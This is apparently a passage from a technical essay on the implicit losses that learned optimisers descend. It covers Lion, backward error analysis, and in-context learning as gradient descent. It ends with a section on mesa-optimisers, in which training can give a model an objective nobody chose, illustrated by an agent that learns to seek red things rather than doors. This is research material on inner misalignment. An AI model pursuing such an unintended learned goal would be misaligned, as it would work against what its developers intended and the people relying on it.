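Both partial derivatives are zero when (x − y) + λx = 0 and −(x − y) + λy = 0. Adding the equations gives λ(x + y) = 0, and subtracting them gives (2 + λ)(x − y) = 0. For any positive λ, the only solution is x = y = 0, so we cannot infer the strength of the penalty from the end point. The strength does affect the path, because L̃ has curvature 2 + λ across the line x = y and λ along it. With λ = 0.01 and the ordinary metric, a run approaches the line about 200 times faster than it moves along it.

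The end point doesn't determine the form of the penalty either. L is zero at the origin and never negative, so adding any penalty that is lowest only at (0, 0) gives the sum a unique minimum there. Possible penalties include |x| + |y|, x⁴ + y⁴ and ln(1 + x² + y²). Even x² alone would work, because minimising L also requires y = x.

The gradient of L is (x − y, y − x), which is zero everywhere on the line x = y and does not depend on x + y. An optimiser whose only input is the gradient, like the GRUs of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, therefore could not use it to locate the origin. The optimiser of Metz and colleagues also receives the parameter values and running averages of them, and the drift towards the origin probably depends on these inputs.

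Scoring the optimiser on validation loss rewards regularisation, which would explain why it acquired the pull. But the meta-training tasks also included quadratic bowls and simple two-parameter functions. If their minima tended to lie near the origin, the optimiser may instead have learned to move parameters towards it. Meta-training the same optimiser on the same tasks, but scoring it on training loss, would help to separate these explanations.

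### The problem that Lion solves

Lion, the rule that came out of an automated search over programs, has a formula short enough to analyse. With step size α and weight decay λ, it is

mₜ₊₁ = β₂mₜ − (1 − β₂)∇L(θₜ),

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α[sign(β₁mₜ − (1 − β₁)∇L(θₜ)) − λθₜ].

Nobody derived this rule from a loss. In 2023, however, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, identified the problem that it solves. The resting condition already shows the answer. If m does not change, the first line gives m = −∇L, so the sign in the second line is that of −∇L. If θ does not change either, then for every weight

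λθᵢ = sign(−∂ᵢL).

As is usual at a kink, let sign(0) stand for any number from −1 to 1. A weight at rest then satisfies |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ. If its partial derivative is not zero, the weight sits exactly at 1/λ or −1/λ, on the side where going further would lower the loss. These are the first-order conditions for minimising L subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) combines them, for weights within the bound, into one equation:

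λθ·∇L + Σᵢ|∂ᵢL| = 0.

The left side is never negative within the bound, so it also measures how far a run still is from satisfying the conditions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with L = (θ₁ − 1.5)² + θ₂². With λ = 1.5 the bound is 0.67, and Lion ends on it at (0.67, 0). With λ = 0.5 the bound is 2, so the minimum at (1.5, 0) lies inside it and Lion ends there. Gradient descent with the same weight decay of 0.5 would end at (1.2, 0). The same term −λθ adds a quadratic penalty to the loss in gradient descent but a hard limit on the weights in Lion.

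Weights that start outside the bound soon come inside it. *LionMuon* (2026) rewrites updates of this type in a form that makes the reason visible. With s for the vector of signs, Lion's second line becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − αλ)θₜ + αλ(s/λ).

If αλ < 1, each step mixes the current weights with s/λ, a point within the bound, so it multiplies any excess over the bound by at most 1 − αλ. When Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

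This part of the argument doesn't depend on the loss. It would hold even if the signs were random, and it shows that the weights stay bounded under any optimiser that combines steps of bounded size with weight decay, including Celo2, whatever Celo2's network outputs. Weights staying within a bound is therefore no evidence that the rule minimises anything within it.

### A Lyapunov function for Lion

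To show that Lion lowers the loss inside the bound, Chen and colleagues found a Lyapunov function of θ and m together. They replaced the sign by the gradient of any convex function K. Lion itself has K(m) = Σ|mᵢ|. In its simplest continuous form the rule is

dm/dt = −∇L(θ) − m, dθ/dt = ∇K(m) − λθ.

The argument also needs the conjugate of K, defined as K*(p) = max over m of p·m − K(m). For Lion, K*(p) is 0 if every |pᵢ| ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise. The Lyapunov function is

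E(θ, m) = L(θ) + (1/λ)K*(λθ) + [K*(λθ) + K(m) − λm·θ].

By the definition of K*, the bracket is never negative, and the best choice of m makes it zero. Minimising E over m therefore leaves

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (1/λ)K*(λθ),

which for Lion is L inside the bound and infinite outside. Differentiating E along the motion and writing q = ∇K*(λθ), so that λθ = ∇K(q), we find that most terms cancel:

dE/dt = −(1 + λ)(m − q)·(∇K(m) − ∇K(q)).

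The gradient of a convex function never changes against the direction of movement, so the product is never negative and E never rises. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), which extends the analysis to Muon, points out that L̃ alone need not fall steadily.

The tanh rule gives a smooth example. If K(m) = Σ ln cosh mᵢ, then ∇K is tanh, and K* is the convex cost of movement ψ that described the tanh rule earlier. When we add momentum and weight decay, the implicit loss is L + (1/λ)ψ(λθ), so ψ now limits the size of each parameter rather than its speed.

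The continuous proof assumes that K is smooth and that β₁ is not negative. To conclude that runs approach stationary points of L̃, it also assumes that ∇K* is strictly monotonic, so K* can have no flat parts. Lion's K has kinks, and its K* is flat everywhere inside the bound. For non-smooth K, Chen and colleagues prove a separate finite-step result that guarantees convergence only to within an error proportional to α.

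On the loss of Metz and colleagues, the gradient components for x and y are always opposite. If m starts at zero, Lion's two signed steps are therefore also opposite, or both zero, and x + y changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it by the factor 1 − αλ at every step. So Lion also ends close to (0, 0). Yet L̃ is zero all along the line within the bound, so it doesn't explain the movement towards the origin. With m = 0, a run on the line keeps drifting while E stays constant, which rules out gradient descent on E in any metric. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that every zero-loss setting within the bound is a possible limit for rules of this type, but the proof relies on choosing a value for sign(0) that keeps the run in place, whereas the run drifts in standard code because sign(0) is set to 0.

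The implicit loss also depends on which weights are decayed. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) skips the decay for weights that momentum is pushing away from zero. With this change, the rule has a Lyapunov function without the K* term, and the bound no longer applies.

There is no general recipe for deriving such a function, and the proof that goes with it, from the formula of an update rule. Chen and colleagues started from inequalities they knew to be true and worked backwards "with some guesswork". Liu recalls in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that the team at first doubted the algorithm and tried hard to find more principled variants. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) offers a computer-assisted procedure that turns a tight convergence proof into a Lyapunov function, and reports four new proofs found with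 it. The procedure needs a convergence proof to start from, and nobody has one for a typical meta-trained network.

Lion shows that a search that selects only for performance can produce a rule with an exact implicit loss. It is weak evidence about learned optimisers in general, because the search assembled Lion from familiar parts such as momentum and weight decay. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the result is a coincidence.

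### The loss that finite steps follow

Backward error analysis also starts from a formula, but it proceeds by routine calculation. One looks for a smooth path that the optimiser's steps follow, rather than measuring how far they stray from a smooth path of steepest descent. The result is a modified loss, usually written as a series in powers of the step size.

For gradient descent with step size α, suppose that the path obeys dθ/dt = −∇L + αg, where g is an unknown correction. Over a time α, up to terms in α³, it covers

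−α∇L + α²g + ½α²H∇L.

The last term appears because the gradient changes along the way. The actual step is −α∇L, so g must equal −½H∇L, which is −¼∇|∇L|². The path is therefore steepest descent on

L̃ = L + (α/4)|∇L|².

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) describes Barrett and Dherin's result that gradient descent steps on a loss L closely follow the continuous gradient flow of a modified loss L̃, which is L plus a term that penalises steep places. Each step is still an exact gradient step on L, so the same run has two implicit losses, L for the steps and L̃ for the curve through them. With L = ½θ² and α = 0.2, a step multiplies θ by 0.8. Following L continuously for the same time multiplies it by 0.819, and following L̃ multiplies it by 0.803. The method breaks down when steps are long. In this example, if α is above 1, θ changes sign at every step. No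 smooth flow in one dimension can do that, because θ would have to pass through 0, where the flow stops.

Memory modifies the loss in a similar way. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, replace every past gradient in a rule by an estimate based on the current θ. Heavy-ball momentum was at about θ + kα∇L/(1 − β) k steps ago, so the gradient there was about

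∇L + [kα/(1 − β)]H∇L.

Adding these up with weights βᵏ gives gradient descent with learning rate α/(1 − β) on

L̃ = L + αβ/(2(1 − β)²) · |∇L|².

With β = 0.9 the coefficient is 45α. The same calculation works for the trained GRUs near a minimum, where their memory consists of several momentum modes with rates αⱼ and decay factors βⱼ. If the steps are small, their coefficient is ½Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ/(1 − βⱼ)². One could therefore compute an approximate implicit loss from quantities that Maheswaranathan and colleagues have already extracted.

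Momentum can follow a modified loss in θ alone if the steps are small enough, although, as found earlier, it usually rotates near a minimum. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) shows that with such steps, runs quickly approach a surface on which the velocity is a function of θ, and that on this surface momentum is exactly gradient descent on a modified loss. For a quadratic with curvature h and β = 0.9, the series for this loss converges when αh is below 0.0026, the value at which rotation begins. At αh = 0.002, momentum on the surface multiplies θ by 0.9735 per step, while the formula above gives 0.9764 and L alone gives 0.98. At more usual values such as αh = 0.1, the run rotates, no such surface exists, and the series is not valid.

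Minibatches add another term to the implicit loss under momentum. Averaged over random orderings of the data, this term penalises the variance of the per-example gradients, divided by the batch size. The recovered loss therefore depends on the batch size as well as the update rule.

For Adam, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida obtained a correction that usually has the opposite sign. Let β be the decay factor for the running average of gradients and ρ the one for squared gradients. As long as the gradients are well above Adam's small stabilising constant, Adam approximately follows steepest descent in the metric diag(|∂ᵢL|) on

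L̃ = L + (α/2)[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] Σᵢ|∂ᵢL|.

Because ρ is usually larger than β, the bracket is negative, which lowers the modified loss in steep places. The researchers trained image classifiers with Adam on the full data set and found that models generalised worse where the formula predicted a stronger effect. When the gradients are small compared with the stabilising constant, the sign reverses and L̃ penalises |∇L|² again.

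The formula can be inaccurate at common settings. With β = 0.9, ρ = 0.999 and α = 0.001, the coefficient is −0.99. For L = ½θ² this gives L̃ = ½θ² − 0.99|θ|, whose minima are at ±0.99. Adam does not stop there, because its recent gradients all have the same sign. The expansion assumes that the gradient barely changes over the memory of the running averages. Here that memory is about 1,000 steps, which is enough for Adam to move θ, and therefore the gradient, by about 1.

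Another limit is that, for any rule, the corrected vector field this calculation produces may not be a gradient. Cattaneo and Shigida show that even for full-batch momentum, the smooth curve through the steps is in general not steepest descent on any modified loss once corrections beyond the first are included.

### What the updates leave open

Suppose we know the update u exactly at every θ for one task. If the metric M is fixed, the gradient of L̃ is −Mu, which determines L̃ up to an added constant on any connected region. If M is known only up to a positive factor, L̃ is determined only up to the same factor and an added constant.

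If the metric is free, any strict Lyapunov function will do, at least away from fixed points. One way to make new ones is to transform an old one. Let φ be an increasing function with φ′ > 0 everywhere. Then φ(L̃) is an implicit loss in the metric φ′(L̃)M, because the factor φ′ cancels:

−[φ′(L̃)M]⁻¹ φ′(L̃)∇L̃ = −M⁻¹∇L̃.

The slope must not be zero. In the earlier counterexample from Surace and colleagues, x⁴ equals 4V², where V = ½x². This is an increasing function of V, but its slope, 8V, is zero at the minimum, so the metric is zero there too.

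Such transformations preserve the contours of the loss and the order of its values, but other changes do not preserve even the order. The two-valley system from the first section descends V = x₁²(x₁ − 1)² + x₂², whose valleys at (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally deep. In the metric diag(e^(x₁), 1), the same motion is gradient descent on a loss whose valley at (1, 0) is 0.056 lower than the one at (0, 0), which is nearly the height of the pass between the valleys of V, 0.0625. The metric diag(e^(−x₁), 1) makes (0, 0) the deeper valley instead. If the metric can be chosen freely, the updates do not determine which of two minima has the lower loss, so calling the deeper one the rule's preferred outcome would be unjustified.

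Resting points show where ∇L̃ is zero, whatever the metric. If the metric is continuous and positive definite at a resting point, the number of positive eigenvalues of J there equals the number of directions in which L̃ curves downwards. When J is invertible, this number distinguishes minima from saddles. Neither fact determines how high L̃ is at any resting point.

Limits from many starting points show which resting points attract runs and from where. Each run also shows that L̃ is higher at its start than at its limit, but two runs that end in different valleys don't show which valley is lower. Limits are most informative when the task loss L has many equally good minima, because if runs consistently end at some of these minima rather than others, the cause must be something other than L.

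Each point on an optimisation path constrains the implicit loss L̃. If the metric is known, each update u determines the whole gradient ∇L̃. If the metric can vary freely from point to point, an update only restricts ∇L̃ to the half of all directions that satisfy ∇L̃·u < 0, and the speed of the run adds no information because rescaling the metric can account for it. A constant but unknown metric gives an intermediate constraint. For example, the linear rule u = (−θ₁, −4θ₂) is then consistent with the losses ½(c₁θ₁² + 4c₂θ₂²) for any positive c₁ and c₂. For a nonlinear rule in which all the parameters interact, a constant metric may not exist, but if one does, the updates usually determine the loss up to a single scale factor.

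New tasks test something that no amount of data from one task can test: whether there is a formula that turns each L into the right L̃. The following table compares four explanations for a run that ends at the origin on the loss of Metz and colleagues, and their predictions for a second loss with a different line of minima. (Lion starts with m = 0.)

| Explanation | End on ½(x − y)² | End on ½(x + y − 2)² |
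|---|---|---|
| Penalty (λ/2)(x² + y²) | (0, 0) | x = y = 2/(2 + λ) |
| Penalty λ times the sum of absolute values, with λ < 2 | (0, 0) | Some point with x, y ≥ 0 and x + y = 2 − λ, depending on the start |
| Penalty (λ/2)x² | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Lion with weight decay λ < 1 | Close to (0, 0) | Close to (1, 1) |

The second task separates the explanations and, for the first two, shows the strength of the penalty. If λ is very small, the squared-norm penalty and Lion still predict almost the same end point, but a third task with minima far from the origin can separate them. On ½(x + y − 40)² with λ = 0.1, the squared-norm penalty predicts an end point of about (19, 19), while Lion stops at its bound, (10, 10).

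## Whether in-context learning is gradient descent on an implicit loss

Most of the optimisers discussed so far received a task loss from the user, and the question was whether they descended that loss or another one. A language model that learns from examples in its prompt receives no loss, so if it performs gradient descent, the loss must be implicit.

### The forward pass as a training run

If a prompt lists several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and ends with an unlabelled one, a large language model can often supply the missing label. More examples tend to help, although the model's weights stay fixed. This ability to learn from the prompt is called in-context learning. Whatever the model learns about the task this way exists only in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt.

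Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token collect information from other tokens.

We can treat a transformer as a learned optimiser whose settings φ are its weights. Ordinary training on many prompts is the meta-training, one pass through the layers is a run, and each layer is a step. Shoji and colleagues say their theorem covers in-context learning, with the layer number as time. The parameters θ are harder to locate because, as Mittal and colleagues point out, it is not easy to tell which activations describe the task and which belong to the prediction. For linear regression, however, we can infer θ from the model's behaviour. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for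 In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the examples fixed, ask for predictions at many new inputs x, and fit the θ for which θ·x comes closest to those predictions.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Let the prompt contain n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let the loss be the squared error of a linear model:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

At θ = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore leads to θ₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which predicts

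θ₁·x = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

for a new input x.

Attention computes a sum of the same form. It derives a key and a value from every token, and a query from the token it is updating. It adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention passes the match scores through a softmax, so that they are positive and sum to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the inner product of key and query directly. If each token holds a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), the layer's weights can make xᵢ the key, yᵢ the value and x the query. After scaling by η/n, the output is exactly the prediction above. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022).

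For example, let x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (1, 1) with y₂ = 3. For the query (0, 1), the inner products are 0 and 1, so with η = 1 the layer outputs ½(2·0 + 3·1) = 1.5. A gradient step from zero gives θ₁ = (2.5, 1.5), which also predicts 1.5.

The layer also updates the examples, replacing each yᵢ with the residual yᵢ − θ₁·xᵢ. The gradient at θ₁ is −1/n times the sum of each residual times its input, so a second layer with the same weights takes the second gradient step. In the example, the residuals are −0.5 and −1, and θ₂ = (1.75, 1). A stack of such layers performs one gradient step per layer without storing θ.

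### What training finds in linear models

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing a trained transformer's final predictions, its predictions after each layer, or its weights with those of the gradient descent construction. Agreement in final predictions is the weakest evidence, because gradient descent and Newton's method, if run long enough, both reach the solution given by the exact formula for least squares.

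Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing new problems at every training step. They compared it with one gradient step from zero, using a learning rate tuned on 10,000 problems. On 10,000 further problems, the layer and the gradient step made almost the same predictions and implied almost the same θ. Both also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. The comparison of weights was the most convincing evidence. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

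With more layers, the trained models beat plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched those of a variant called GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γnH)x,

where H is the Hessian of L, so that nH = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The transformation applies to the query as well as the examples. In terms of the original inputs, the second layer therefore makes the update

u = −η(I − γnH)²∇L.

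This has the form −P∇L with P symmetric, and P is positive definite unless 1/γ is an eigenvalue of nH. GD++ is then gradient descent on the task loss in the metric P⁻¹. Because P is built from H, PH is symmetric too, so each step is also ordinary gradient descent on a different quadratic with the same minimum and more even curvature. With 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues of nH between 0.097 and 7.7 and a learned γ of 0.099. With these values, the transformation reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16. The evidence for a match in weights was weaker than for one layer, because averaging a five-layer model's weights with the constructed ones raised its loss.

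Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the best weights for a single linear-attention layer. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the true θ is equally likely to point in any direction, one optimal layer takes the step −P∇L from zero with

P⁻¹ = [(n + 1)Σ + tr(Σ)I]/n.

When the prompt contains few examples, the term tr(Σ)I limits how much the layer scales up the gradient in directions where the inputs vary little. With 20 examples and input variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, P multiplies the gradient by 5.3 times as much in the direction with the smallest variance as in those with the largest. With Σ⁻¹ alone, the ratio would be 16.

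For models with several layers, Ahn and colleagues proved only that solutions with P proportional to Σ⁻¹ are, in effect, stationary points of training. They also trained three-layer linear models on problems with five inputs and 20 examples, this time drawing the true θ with covariance Σ⁻¹. The learned matrices approached multiples of Σ⁻¹ and came no closer to multiples of the identity. These models therefore perform gradient descent in a metric other than the usual one. The claim is not trivial, because the distribution of the training data determines this metric, apart from the learning rates, before the model sees a prompt.

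### Newton's method and a metric that adapts to the prompt

Fu and colleagues argue that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax attention, on linear regression problems. To obtain a prediction from each layer, they trained a separate readout for it. They then compared these predictions with iterative Newton, which improves an estimate Q of the inverse of nH:

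Qₖ₊₁ = 2Qₖ − Qₖ(nH)Qₖ, θₖ = Qₖ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains in a given direction, whereas each gradient descent step multiplies it by a constant. If 99 per cent of the error remains at the start, ten Newton iterations reduce it to 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.003 per cent. Gradient descent with a factor of 0.99 per step needs 1,024 steps to reach the same level. In the trained transformer, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Prompts with very uneven curvature slow gradient descent badly but had little effect on the transformer.

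These results are hard to reconcile with ordinary gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. They are compatible with gradient descent in another metric, however, because the definition of Qₖ₊₁ gives

θₖ₊₁ − θₖ = Qₖ(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − nHθₖ) = −nQₖ∇L(θₖ).

Every Qₖ is symmetric, and it is positive definite if H is invertible and the starting estimate is small enough. Iterative Newton is therefore gradient descent on the task loss in a metric that changes from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues themselves mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and others that a variant of gradient descent can mimic iterative Newton. The two accounts differ mainly in where the metric comes from. In the models of Ahn and colleagues, training fixes it for all prompts, while a Newton-like transformer computes it from the examples in each prompt.

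Fu and colleagues' evidence comes from the predictions after each layer, not from the weights. A readout trained for one layer shows what information is available at that layer, but not how later layers use it. They also prove that a transformer can carry out one Newton iteration per layer. Each middle layer of the trained model achieved about three, so these layers must do something that this construction does not.

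### When the matrix is not symmetric

Linear attention does not require P to be symmetric. Ahn and colleagues show that a layer can perform the step θ ← θ − A∇L(θ) with any matrix A. The matrix was symmetric in their trained models because Σ⁻¹ is symmetric.

Suppose that A is not symmetric but still lowers the loss on every prompt when the steps are small. Its symmetric part B = ½(A + Aᵀ) must then be positive definite. Now choose a prompt whose Hessian is H = B⁻¹. With K = ½(A − Aᵀ), we have

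AH = I + KB⁻¹.

KB⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as the antisymmetric matrix B^(−½)KB^(−½), which are imaginary and not all zero. AH therefore has some non-real eigenvalues, so by the real-eigenvalue test the update is not gradient descent on any smooth loss in any smooth metric near that prompt's solution. So if a fixed A always lowers the loss, its update is gradient descent in a smooth metric on every prompt only if A is symmetric.

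A layer that fails the test on one prompt may pass it on another. Let A = [[1, −2], [0, 2]]. On a prompt with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues of AH are 0.5 and 1, so the layer passes. On the earlier prompt, with the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are 0.5 ± 0.5i, so it fails. For a one-layer linear model, the test requires only the model's predictions. Since θ₁ = −A∇L(0), A can be found by fitting θ₁ on several prompts and comparing it with ∇L(0).

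Causal attention is another source of asymmetry in language models. Each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so the residual for each example reflects only the examples up to that point. If r is the list of residuals, a linear layer of the basic kind changes it by −(η/n)Tr, where Tᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues of T are the squared lengths of the inputs, so they are real. But if all inputs have the same length, T has a full set of eigenvectors only when the inputs are mutually orthogonal. When inputs of equal length are not mutually orthogonal, repeated causal layers do not perform gradient descent on any loss over the residuals in a smooth metric, even though each layer has the weights of the original construction.

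### Softmax attention and next-token prediction

Von Oswald and colleagues also tried softmax attention. A single softmax head (one set of keys, queries and values) did not match a gradient step, but adding a second closed much of the gap. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which is about 1 + a when the match a between a key and a query is small. The constant 1 adds an unwanted term, which the second head can subtract. When they inspected the trained heads, the unwanted terms nearly cancelled.

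Alternatively, we can treat exp(xᵢ·x) as a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals an inner product once the inputs are mapped to a larger set of features. If the layer doesn't divide the weights to make them sum to 1, it then takes a gradient step for a linear model on those features. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests only that transformers "may" learn this kind of kernel gradient descent for classification.

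The softmax's division by row sums changes which loss the layer descends. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between examples, and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the layer has no causal mask and treats keys and queries alike, it changes the residuals r by −D⁻¹Kr, up to a learning rate. This is gradient descent on ½rᵀKr in the metric D, rather than ordinary gradient descent on the squared residuals, so the softmax alone does not rule out an implicit loss.

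A further gap between these models and language models is that their designers trained them explicitly to solve regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. Synthetic dynamical systems generated the sequences, and in the simplest case each observation is a fixed matrix times the one before. The proposed implicit loss at time t is

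Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ |sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ|², summed over the pairs observed so far,

where s is an observation and Φ is the model's current estimate of the matrix. The researchers call the learned inner process a mesa-optimiser, because training produced it and nobody designed it.

To take a gradient step on this loss, an attention layer needs tokens that contain two successive observations, but the model receives them one at a time. An early layer therefore has to copy each observation into the next token. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but did much worse for observations further back. When the observations revealed only part of the system's state, and the model needed a longer history, the probe could recover several earlier observations. This fits the hypothesis, although many other algorithms would also need to copy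 observations. The researchers also note that simply stacking causal layers gives a biased method, probably slower than gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their alternative uses the earlier layers to precondition the data and then takes a single gradient step.

The construction does not show whether training can produce such an optimiser. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that it can, under a condition on the data. They also show that the resulting optimiser recovers the distribution of the sequences only under a stronger condition, so training can produce an inner optimiser that fails to recover it.

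### The gap to pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this evidence does not carry over to models trained on natural text. Showing that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent does not show that pretraining leads to such weights. They examined the constructed weights and then the behaviour of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model.

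In the construction, over 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the coordinates that describe the tokens fills the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing the computation. The rank would be a better test, because rotation preserves it. If inputs and outputs are the same size, as Shen and colleagues assume, the constructed key matrix has half of full rank.

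They also ask how a transformer could know the factor η/n, which depends on the number of examples. Softmax attention automatically supplies a similar factor, because it divides by a sum over the tokens. Another objection is that the weights of GPT-J, a second language model, kept changing during training while its in-context performance stayed about the same. This shows that many settings of the weights support in-context learning, but it does not rule out gradient descent, because the construction fixes only certain products of matrices, and only up to scale.

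The order of the examples is a more serious difficulty. Gradient descent on their average loss gives the same result in any order. LLaMA-7B does not. Shen and colleagues presented eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and the model's output probabilities varied more than after fine-tuning (further training of the weights) with gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam. This rules out full-batch gradient descent on a loss that treats all examples equally. An implicit loss could, however, give later examples more weight:

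L̃(θ) = ½ Σᵢ cᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ depends on the position in the prompt. Gradient descent on this loss is sensitive to order, and one could estimate the weights cᵢ from the model's responses to reordered prompts. Causal attention is another possible cause.

Finally, they compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or a single value matrix in a middle or deep layer. The ten most probable next tokens differed more between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. In-context learning was usually more accurate than fine-tuning. On the news items, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent.

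These results count strongly against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model encoded in the activations, because that model's parameters need not match any particular value matrix. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis. Two years later, in October 2025, Mittal and colleagues still considered it unclear how the findings on gradient descent generalise beyond specific set-ups.

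### Layers built from a known loss

Instead of looking for an inner loss in a trained transformer, one can build a layer from a chosen loss. The mesa-layer of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues is an example. For keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, it computes the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σⱼ |vⱼ − Φkⱼ|² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²,

summed over the tokens so far, and outputs Φq for the query q. Training determines the keys, values, queries and λ. When λ is very small, so that the penalty is strong, Φ is nearly proportional to Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ and the layer reduces to linear attention, up to scale.

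The layer does not have to solve the whole problem again for each token. It can update the previous solution:

Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ − (Φₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀRₜ, with Rₜ = (Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹.

The factor before Rₜ is the gradient of the newest token's squared error. Since Rₜ is symmetric and positive definite, each update is a gradient descent step on that error in the metric Rₜ⁻¹. The earlier DeltaNet architecture takes a gradient step on the same error in the Euclidean metric. Layers that learn from the prompt by such explicit gradient steps are often called test-time training layers.

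While the layer reads a given prompt, the target vₜ does not depend on the current parameters, Φₜ₋₁, as it would in temporal-difference learning. But when the model reads text it generated, later targets do depend on Φ's earlier predictions.

Even here, the designers know only the form of the loss. Training determines what the keys and values represent, so we can know that a layer fits vⱼ from kⱼ by least squares without knowing what it is predicting. When a network has several such layers, each minimises its own loss on the output of the previous layer, so the network as a whole may not descend any single function.

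## Whether an implicit loss is a goal

If a learned optimiser performs gradient descent on an implicit loss, it is tempting to say that the optimiser is trying to minimise that loss. The argument for saying so has three premises:

1. The rule's updates are gradient descent on L̃.
2. A system that descends L̃ optimises L̃.
3. What a system optimises is its goal.

The learned optimiser therefore has the goal L̃, which may differ from both the task loss and the meta-objective. If the argument is sound, a symmetry test on a Jacobian could show that training has given a system a goal nobody chose.

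### Mesa-optimisers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the main source of concern about such goals. It defines a mesa-optimiser as a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Training selects the model using a base objective, while the model selects its own outputs using a mesa-objective, which no programmer specified. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

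Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it is. They define a system's behavioural objective as what its behaviour appears to optimise, as recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

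In these terms, the meta-objective F is the base objective, and an implicit loss inferred from updates is a behavioural objective. The argument works only if the implicit loss is also a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude ordinary learned optimisers from mesa-optimisation, because optimising is their assigned task. Mesa-optimisation occurs when a model trained for another task learns to optimise because doing so helps with that task. The in-context learners that von Oswald and colleagues trained to predict sequences fit that description better than Celo2 does. We would expect Celo2 to descend the task loss, and the worry would be that it also descends something else.

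### A loss for every rule

If any metric is allowed, almost every rule that steadily lowers some function satisfies the first premise, so that premise is too weak to support a conclusion about goals. Utility functions have the same problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises a utility function fitted to its own behaviour. The frozen-target loss ½‖θ − τ‖² is trivial in the same way, because it reproduces any update rule.

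If we fix the metric in advance, the premise that a learned optimiser performs gradient descent on an implicit loss can be false. But the premise would probably be only approximately true of most trained optimisers, so the argument would have to start from an approximate implicit loss.

### A ball in a bowl

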